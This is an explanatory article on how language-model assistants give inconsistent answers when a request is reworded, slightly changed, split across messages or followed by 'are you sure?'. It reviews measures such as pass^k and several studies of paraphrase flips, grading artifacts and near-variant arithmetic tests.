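# Brittleness of Language-Model Assistants to Rephrasing and Follow-Up Questions, and Why a Good Demonstration Does Not Predict Everyday Reliability

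## What does it mean for an assistant to be brittle?

A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests written in ordinary language. It is brittle if it handles a request well but fails after a change that should make no difference or that a competent person would handle easily. For example, it may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the user rephrases it, changes a date, spreads the details over three messages or asks "are you sure?"

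A prompt is the text a user gives the assistant, along with any images or files. A run is one attempt by the model at one prompt. A flip is a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, after a change that should not matter.

Brittleness matters most to someone who has seen an assistant do well and must decide whether to rely on it. They may have watched a demonstration for which the presenter chose the prompts or edited the takes, or they may have tried a few prompts themselves. A good answer shows that the assistant can do the task, but it takes separate measurements to learn how often it will do the task for other people, who word their requests differently and ask follow-up questions.

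### How a prompt becomes a reply

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model learns patterns from large amounts of text during training, including which words tend to appear together. It then builds a reply by predicting likely next tokens one at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In OpenAI's example, a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" could continue with "right", "around" or "back".

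At each step, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. Everything that follows depends on that token. Suppose a customer asks whether she has to pay again, and the model gives a 90% probability to a reply that starts with "No" and 10% to one that starts with "Yes" (the figures are invented). About nine runs in ten correctly start with "No". In the other one, "Yes" is already part of the text, and the model may well go on to explain a payment she doesn't owe.

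Two runs of the same prompt can differ because each run draws tokens at random from the same probabilities. Rewording the prompt changes those probabilities, because the model computes them from the exact tokens it receives. Operators can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token, but replies from shared servers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the changing load on the server.

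If someone tests an assistant by hand and the answer changes after one rewording, the rewording may have caused the change, or the answer might have changed anyway if they had rerun the original prompt. Telling these apart requires running the original prompt several times.

### One request, five changes

Suppose a customer's monthly subscription renews on the first of each month. On 10 June she writes: "Cancel my subscription at the end of this month. Do I have to pay again?" The assistant is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools as well as answer questions, and it can look up her account and change it. It should set the cancellation for 30 June and answer "no".

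| Change | What the customer does | Should the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Sends the same words again, from the same starting point | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Writes "End my plan when June is over. Is there another bill coming?" | Yes |
| Near variant | Writes "Cancel my subscription at the end of next month. Do I have to pay again?" | No: the date becomes 31 July, and she owes one more payment |
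| Same details over several messages | Writes that she wants to cancel, then adds the date, then asks about payment | Yes, once the last detail is in |
| Follow-up | After the reply, writes "Are you sure? I thought there was one more payment." | Yes, since she has offered no new fact |

"The same answer" here means the same date, the same action and the same "no", even if the assistant phrases them differently each time. For an agent, a fair rerun also requires restoring the account first, because otherwise there will be nothing left to cancel.

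*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar paraphrase, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", as an example of a rewording that should not make an agent fail. A strict paraphrase asks for exactly the same thing, which is harder to guarantee than it looks. At a company that sells a phone plan and a magazine subscription, those two requests mean different things, and an assistant that treated them alike would be wrong. The accuracy of any count of paraphrase failures therefore depends on whether the paraphrases ask for the same thing.

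With the near variant, the opposite danger is that the assistant repeats its answer when the answer should change. An assistant that told every customer "no further payment" would pass the rerun and the paraphrase but misinform the customer who leaves in July. A test made only of paraphrases cannot catch this fault. Some near variants don't change the correct answer. For example, if the original customer adds that she is cancelling because she is moving house, she still owes nothing.

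Spreading a request over several messages turns a single-turn exchange (one message, one reply) into a multi-turn one. Researchers call it sharding when they deliberately cut a complete instruction into pieces this way. The final result should be the same as if the request had come in one message, but the replies along the way should be different. After her first message, the assistant should ask when she wants to leave. An agent that cancels immediately has done something she did not want, and her second message comes too late to prevent it.

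Follow-ups vary the most of the five, because the right response depends on what the new message contains. If she only expresses doubt, she gives the assistant no evidence about her account. If she had written that she was on an annual contract, the assistant should have checked again and perhaps changed its answer. She might also ask something new, such as whether she can keep using the service until the 30th. That question has its own right answer, which must be consistent with the earlier one.

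### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does so across runs, wordings and conditions. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study above, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the everyday sense of the word, in which a reliable coworker does not get something right today and the same thing wrong tomorrow.

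Researchers measure brittleness in different ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines capability as the average success rate over repeated runs, and reliability as the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limited harm when it fails). Rerunning an identical prompt tests consistency, and rephrasing it tests robustness.

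Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Constant failure scores 1 by design, because the aim is to measure reliability independently of accuracy. This makes some sense, since people can learn not to give an agent a task it always fails. Still, the customer with the unwanted subscription would hardly call that agent reliable. In everyday use, people mean something closer to the stricter notion, success on every run.

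Consistency matters when there is a right answer or a right action, but it is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues remark that a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job.

### Two ways to count success

Two measures express the gap between capability and reliability. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k versions of the model's program passed the tests. That suits a programmer who can run the tests and throw away the failures. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks,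 and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Suppose that each run succeeds 90% of the time and that the runs are independent. The chance that eight runs all succeed, pass^8, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If eight customers send the same request, there is therefore about a 57% chance that at least one of them gets a failure. The chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds, pass@8, is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the two measures are equal for a single run and move apart as the number of runs, k, grows. A higher success rate narrows the gap, but even at 99% per run, pass^8 is only about 92%. At 99.9%, it is about 99%.

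The calculation assumes that every task has the same success rate, but real tasks vary. Two assistants could both average 90% over ten tasks and have different pass^8 scores. If one succeeds 90% of the time on each task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the other always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Users could tell the two apart, because they could learn which task to avoid with the second assistant, while the first could fail on any task.

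For this reason, testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If an assistant succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible pairs, of which 36 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.8. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Even the ordinary average requires more than one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that the single-run scores of coding agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

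*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. It succeeded on every attempt at 15 tasks (a pass^3 of 0.312), on one or two attempts at 11, and on none at 22. It therefore succeeded at least once on 26 tasks (a pass@3 of 0.542). A presenter who could record three takes could have shown a success on any of those 26. Someone with a single attempt would have had good reason to expect success on only 15, and three successes are weak evidence even for those.

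The same method works across wordings instead of runs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording with the share it gets right in all of them. Its results for 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, show that the gap persists in newer systems than those in which researchers first measured it.

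### Where the idea comes from

Since before chat assistants existed, software engineers have used "metamorphic" tests, which change a program's input and check that the output changes or stays the same, as it should. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this approach to language software with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and its directional tests make one that should change the answer in a known direction. These tests are forerunners of the paraphrase and the near variant. They are also practical because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only how the two answers should relate.

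The tests included Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative, as it stood in November 2019. Changing a place name in tweets to airlines changed the service's verdict in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the score more positive in 34.6% of cases. The edits were small and artificial, and the classifier was narrow, so these rates are weak evidence about assistants today, but the tests did reveal faults that ordinary accuracy scores had missed.

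*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested factual knowledge with 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, each with a blank for the model to fill in. For example, models had to name where the series *Homeland* "premiered" and where it "originally aired". BERT-large, an early model that completes gaps in sentences and cannot hold a conversation, was right 48.1% of the time on the standard wording. It gave matching answers to 61.1% of the pairs of wordings. It was right on every wording for only 29.5% of the facts, though at least one wording produced the right answer for 65.7%. These results came from an easier version of the task, in which the model could choose only from plausible answers. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but 23.1% accurate, so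 consistency should not be valued on its own.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the wording of prompts fixed and varied only their layout, such as capitalization, spacing, and the mark between a label like "Answer" and the text after it. On one task, this changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta, by 76 percentage points. That well-known figure is the gap between the best and worst layouts in the most sensitive case among 53 tasks. With ten randomly chosen layouts per task, the median gap across models and numbers of worked examples in the prompt was 7.5 points. The prompts also looked more like exam forms than like messages to an assistant. Even so, 7.5 points is a lot for changes in punctuation and spacing, and a layout that worked well for one model often did not work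 well for another.

Brittleness here concerns people who want the assistant to succeed and whose wording naturally varies. Sclar and colleagues tested only layouts that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose, and Rabanser and colleagues also leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. Separate research covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an assistant's rules, and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the assistant will read. An attacker can try thousands of wordings and needs only one that works, but ordinary users are affected by how often the assistant fails on the wordings they would have used anyway.

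## How often does a paraphrase change the answer?

When Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 obscure factual questions in two wordings each, the two answers received different grades about 14% of the time. The figure was 10% for questions that invite a popular misconception, 8% for school arithmetic and 3% for harder mathematics. But the model's average score on the reworded questions stayed within 4.3 points of its score on the originals. Much of the argument over paraphrases comes from people measuring how often grades change and drawing conclusions about average scores, or the reverse.

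### Paraphrases that ask the same thing

The questions came from four public tests: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that many people get wrong because of a common myth), 989 from GSM8K (word problems for schoolchildren) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each. It was told to change the structure in some, for example by reordering clauses, and the tone in others, for example by making the question casual or polite.

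The team discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and another model checked that the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. Agreement on the other two tests fell between those figures.

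Thirteen models answered the questions, including four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). The others were two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size.) The software always picked the most likely token, to keep random sampling from causing differences between answers. Four language models graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. For the mathematics, equal values such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer.

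GPT-4.1 got these shares of the questions right:

| Test | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 70.0% or 87.2% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 84.6% or 88.1% |

Faghih and colleagues report two different figures for "every wording" on the mathematics tests, so those entries are less reliable. On SimpleQA, the model answered about half of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but it got about half of those wrong in at least one other wording.

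Across all models and tests, average accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but grades on individual questions varied much more. The grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases for up to 23% of questions. At least two wordings received different grades for up to 47% of questions. Both of these highest figures are for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study. For GPT-4.1, the first measure ranged from 3.1% on GSM8K to 13.9% on SimpleQA, and the second from 7.7% on MATH-500 to 29.7% on SimpleQA.

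Some of these grade changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, rather than between right and wrong. Qwen 3 0.6B got no SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, yet its grade still changed on 9.1% of them. These changes matter too, because a customer would much rather hear "I don't know" than a confident error. But the study shows only that 23% of questions changed grade, not that 23% went from right to wrong.

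### How an average hides flips

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Somebody rewords all 100, and 9 of the 80 correct answers become wrong, while 7 of the 20 wrong answers become correct. The assistant's score falls by only 2 points, to 78, even though 16 answers switched between correct and wrong.

Those numbers are invented, but GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show the same effect even more clearly. Of 1,040 scored questions, about 45 went from correct in the original wording to not correct when paraphrased, based on the model's most common grade across the paraphrases. About 46 went the other way. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, although the grade changed on roughly 9% of the questions. These changes barely affect a leaderboard comparison of two models, but someone who rephrases one of the 45 questions may no longer get a correct answer.

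Memorization of questions seen during training, a common suspicion about public tests, cannot fully explain why models do well on them. Faghih and colleagues found that rephrasing questions turned many wrong answers right, as well as many right answers wrong. A model that had merely memorized the published wording should lose correct answers when the wording changes, but it would have no reason to gain any.

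A paraphrase can flip an answer between right and wrong only if the model gets some wordings of the question right and others wrong. If the model answers a share p of the wordings correctly, the probability that it gets exactly one of two randomly chosen wordings right is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a question it gets right half the time, 9.5% at a 95% success rate, and zero for a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. The same model will therefore show far more flips on a test full of borderline questions than on one full of easy questions.

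### Having the model rephrase the question

If a model knows an answer but gives it only for some wordings of the question, it might help to have the model try several wordings itself. Faghih and colleagues tested this with seven models on part of SimpleQA. In a single prompt, they told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user meant, and give one answer or admit that it didn't know.

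Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but all six also gave more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, or about nine extra errors for each extra correct answer. It had mostly stopped declining to answer. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no change in wrong answers. GPT-4o, the seventh model, became more cautious and gave fewer correct and wrong answers.

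For most of these models, the method largely just led them to guess more. GPT-4.1's gain looks more like the intended effect, but it was only 2.4 points, and the model still got half of the test questions wrong.

### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model may miss a question because it is hard in any wording, or because one particular wording causes the error. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried to measure these two causes separately. They altered questions from six multiple-choice tests in 15 ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. Some changes were paraphrases, while others added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, or a one-sentence emotional appeal.

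Their method starts from a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt. Each cell holds a 1 if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The total variance of the ones and zeros then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is the result in a cell, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt. The first part measures how much average scores differ between questions, which reflects difficulty. The second measures how much the results for a single question vary between versions, which reflects prompt sensitivity.

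If a model always gets five of ten questions right, always gets three wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their versions, its average score is 0.6 and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across versions, each of the two unstable questions has a variance of 0.25 and the other eight have none, so the average over all ten is 0.05. The prompt's wording therefore accounts for 0.05/0.24, or 21%, of the variance.

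A better model might always get nine questions right and get the tenth right half the time. It would have one unstable question instead of two, but the prompt's share would rise to 0.025/0.0475, or 53%, because the questions would differ little in difficulty.

Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the openly available models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A share of variance is different from the proportion of answers that changed. They ran each prompt only once, so the prompt's share includes any variation that rerunning the same prompt would have produced. They therefore describe that share as an upper bound.

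The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. This table gives the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level noise | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
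| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of about 21% comes from adding a row of quotation marks to each end of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, something few people do when writing to an assistant. The typos were heavy too, since the software gave each word a 50% chance of one. Paraphrasing, the change users make most naturally, did the least harm to every model here except GPT-5.

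GPT-5's drop in score is hard to interpret. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the effect differed greatly between tests. Just adding spaces around punctuation lowered the score by 3.7 points, nearly as much as some of the paraphrases did, so the rewording itself may not have been the problem. The researchers also ran the model at its minimum reasoning setting.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made the questions easier by tidying the language. Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. People's own rewordings are messier, so the small losses in the last column may understate what users would see.

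A single change in wording altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbouring models was enough to count. The rank correlation after a paraphrase was between 0.84 and 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and two swaps between neighbours would give 0.89. Results from one wording are therefore not enough for a buyer to choose between two models with similar scores, but a paraphrase seldom changed the ranking drastically.

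### When a synonym changes the question

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found much larger losses. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two kinds of change separately, either replacing words with synonyms or keeping the words but rearranging the sentence, for example from active to passive.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and the rearranged sentences by 1.6. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a passage and can earn partial credit, the synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points and the rearranged sentences by 2.7. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50, respectively.

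Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. They may be right, but their own example points to a simpler explanation. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym swap changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a name no longer identifies its theory once its words are replaced. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new version. The instructions told the model to preserve technical terms, but it evidently did not always do so, and the researchers report no human check of the results.

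Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which allows a rough comparison. The model lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues swapped in synonyms. It lost an average of 0.8 points across six tests, including MMLU, when Romanou and colleagues changed the vocabulary of the questions. Even if that whole loss had come from MMLU, the model's score there would have dropped by about 5 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options, where the technical terms tend to be, while Romanou and colleagues paraphrased only the questions.

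The same problem may explain why larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84. Removing the term "hierarchy of needs" from a question can only hurt a model that knows the term. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing among four options, so it had little accuracy to lose. Kostić and colleagues take the MMLU result as evidence that scale does not bring robustness, but larger models held up better than smaller ones on SQuAD and AMEGA.

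The 1.6 points for rearranged sentences are therefore a better estimate of how much harmless rewording lowers MMLU scores. The figure for GPT-5-mini was 1.8. Rankings on MMLU barely changed under either kind of rewording, which is unsurprising when the models' scores range from 13% to 86%. They changed more on the other two tests, where, for example, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym swaps.

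### Could the grader be at fault?

A more basic objection is that the models' answers hardly change, and that crude grading makes them appear to. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept the questions the same and varied the instructions around them, using 12 templates that differed, for example, in how the answer was requested and whether the options had letters or numbers.

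A common way to grade multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option as the continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable option as its answer. This method ignores the model's written reply, so it can go wrong if the model was about to write "The correct answer is B". The most likely next token is then "The", and the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D may not reflect the answer the model would have given.

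Hua and colleagues compared this crude method with grading by another language model, which read each full reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the crude method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was about half a point when a language model did the grading.

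Grading by a language model also made rankings more consistent across templates. For the four openly available models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ordinary automatic grading was just as stable on a mathematics test where the software could recognize equivalent expressions.

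This is strong evidence against many of the most alarming reports of swings in average accuracy. Anyone who reports that a model's score depends heavily on the template should first show that the grader can parse the replies.

The study by Hua and colleagues is weaker evidence against flips, because its averages don't show them. As a check on the grading, people marked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same on every template. Hua and colleagues present this as a high rate of agreement and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the human graders marked the answer right. On GPQA Diamond, that figure was 48%.

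The 27% also overstates how often a single rewording matters, because 12 templates give a question 12 chances to show an inconsistency. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of producing an unusual verdict, 27% of questions would show at least one. The inconsistencies are surely less evenly spread than that, with most of them on the harder questions. Still, the share of questions that ever change is always larger than the chance that one particular rewording changes the result, and it grows as testers add wordings. The same applies to the 47% that Faghih and colleagues report. Their figures for two randomly chosen wordings, given at the start of this section, are closer to what two users would experience.

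### When only the form of the reply changes

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, caught the same kind of error in their own work. They tested small, openly available models with five versions of each prompt. One version of the ARC-Challenge prompt told the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. The five main models scored between 10% and 20% with that version, below the 25% expected from guessing. They averaged between 71% and 90% on the other versions.

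When a model does worse than guessing, the test is usually faulty. In this case, the scoring program accepted an answer only if the correct letter came at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the models reasoned in prose and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", they recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy.

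Whether such a format failure matters depends on whether a person or a program reads the reply. Suppose the customer who is cancelling her subscription asks whether she has to pay again, and the assistant answers "You won't be charged after this month" instead of "No". She would understand the reply, but a program that looks for the word "No" would record a failure. If the company uses that program to decide whether to bill her, it could bill her by mistake.

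Sometimes an answer is unusable because its form is wrong. In one experiment by Romanou and colleagues, word-level noise in the prompt cut Qwen 3 32B's score on a programming test from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended logic was still there, but the program would not run. More tolerant grading would have been wrong here because a programmer couldn't use that code.

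Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a large effect that they do not attribute to grading. In two tests where the model had to label a short text, for example as positive or negative, they moved the instruction from beside the request for an answer to before the text. Accuracy fell by between 6 and 47 points in all ten combinations of model and test. The same move made little difference to longer reasoning questions. They suggest that when the text is a single sentence, the model may not be able to tell whether to classify it or continue it, but they did not test this. The five models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the large assistants that most people use, but it is relevant to anyone who plans to run a small model on their own device.

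### A study with no significant effect

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) reported no measurable harm from paraphrases. Ran, Ma and colleagues collected 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and the environment, wrote five paraphrases of each, and ran every model setup three times. The models had to write a short program that computed the answer, and a result counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value, which leaves little room for disputes about grading.

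Accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, excluding two specialized climate models that scored close to zero. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the original problems and the paraphrases after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking of the models also stayed much the same.

The repeated runs help separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs, a check that most of the other studies lacked.

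However, their test concerned average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose the proportions from the invented example held for 436 problems, with one run and one paraphrase each. About 39 answers would go from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right. Seventy tosses of a fair coin often split that unevenly, so a statistical test would find no significant difference in accuracy, even though 70 answers had changed. With five paraphrases and three runs, Ran and colleagues could detect smaller differences, but changes in opposite directions could still cancel out in their averages. Their result is therefore consistent with that of Faghih and colleagues, whose averages also moved little.

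Ran and colleagues did find that the instructions around a problem could affect performance, mainly in the weaker models. The main cause was that those models wrote programs that would not run, not that they misunderstood the physics. This is another format failure, but it matters to anyone who needs a working program.

### How well the flips survive the objections

Researchers can address the objections to the flip results by checking that the paraphrases are equivalent, removing random sampling, and using a grader that accepts any correct form of the answer. Faghih and colleagues took all three precautions, so their study carries more weight here than the larger numbers reported elsewhere. Each precaution has a weakness, though.

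The equivalence check is most doubtful for GSM8K. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If all those pairs were faulty and evenly spread, around half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Leaving out a single detail can make a word problem impossible to solve.

GPT-4.1's results fit this suspicion. Its average accuracy over all wordings of the GSM8K questions was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the originals, but scoring each question by its most common grade across wordings reduced the gap to 0.4 points. So it usually succeeded on most wordings of a question and failed on one or two. Those wordings may have been legitimately harder, or they may have been broken. Oddly, GPT-4.1 was also less consistent on these school problems than on the harder mathematics of MATH-500.

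Faghih and colleagues tested this by also having GPT-5 confirm each GSM8K paraphrase, which raised agreement with the human reviewers to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which a model's original grade differed from its most common one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. So perhaps a third to a half of the strongest models' apparent sensitivity on this test came from poor paraphrases, though the stricter check also left slightly fewer wordings per question. Nearly all of the weaker models' sensitivity remained.

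Even without random sampling, the OpenAI models in this study could give different replies to the same prompt because they ran on shared servers. Some of the flips attributed to wording could be due to this variation, but Faghih and colleagues did not rerun identical prompts, so there is no way to tell how many. But ordinary assistants do sample at random, so their users face variation from both wording and chance.

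The phrasing of an answer can affect how a language model grades it. Requiring three of four graders to agree reduces this risk, but the graders may make the same mistakes. The mathematics tests avoid this problem because software compares the numbers. Flips still occurred there, though for GPT-4.1 they were much rarer than on factual questions.

The objections account for most of the huge swings in average accuracy, but only part of the flip rates of strong models. On SimpleQA, where human reviewers agreed with the paraphrase checks on 96.9% of pairs, GPT-4.1 still gave answers that were graded differently for about one in seven pairs of wordings.

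### Newer models

The main comparison by Faghih and colleagues stops at GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3. For the two mathematics tests, they add GPT-OSS 20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Its original grade differed from its most common grade on 3.6% of the GSM8K questions and 4.4% of the MATH-500 questions, about the same rates as for GPT-4.1.

The other studies tested newer systems but mostly measured averages. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points, and rearranging sentences lowered GPT-5-mini's MMLU score by 1.8 points. GPT-5.5 showed no significant loss on the environmental problems. The exception is GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which lost 5.7 points, though that estimate is uncertain. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. A careful paraphrase would be unlikely to move the average score of one of those models by more than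 a point or two, but a stable average doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

Many newer assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, this cut the share of questions with a changed grade from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500, but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. This may be because reasoning helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact the model has only partly learned. Step-by-step reasoning did little against typos and similar noise in tests by Romanou and colleagues, where it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

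Larger models were also more stable, at least within the Qwen 3 family, where the share of GSM8K questions with a changed grade fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and stability among ten models from different families, but all ten had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

Better models probably change their answers less often when the questions on a given test are reworded, because they get more of those questions right in every wording. But as assistants improve, people bring them harder problems, and the assistants will again get some of these right in one wording and wrong in another.

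## What happens when the request itself changes slightly?

Unlike a paraphrase, a near variant requires the assistant to notice what changed and work out whether the answer changes too. Suppose someone planning a museum trip writes: "Tickets cost €12 each. Groups of ten or more get 25% off. What will ten tickets cost?" The answer is €90.

| Change | New wording | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "What will nine tickets cost?" | €108, because the discount no longer applies |
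| Added irrelevant detail | "Three of us have been before. What will ten tickets cost?" | Still €90 |
| Removed condition | "Groups get 25% off. What will ten tickets cost?" | €90 if ten people count as a group, €120 if not |

An assistant that repeats the earlier calculation would charge €81 for nine tickets. One that tries to use every number might charge for only seven people in the second case. In the third, an assistant that just answers "€90" has guessed the missing rule without telling the customer. (A really helpful one would also point out that nine people should buy ten tickets.)

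### New numbers in old questions

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template had rules to keep the answers sensible, for example by requiring whole numbers. They filled in the blanks 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions.

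They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with one added statement that made no difference to the answer. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant statement |
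|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
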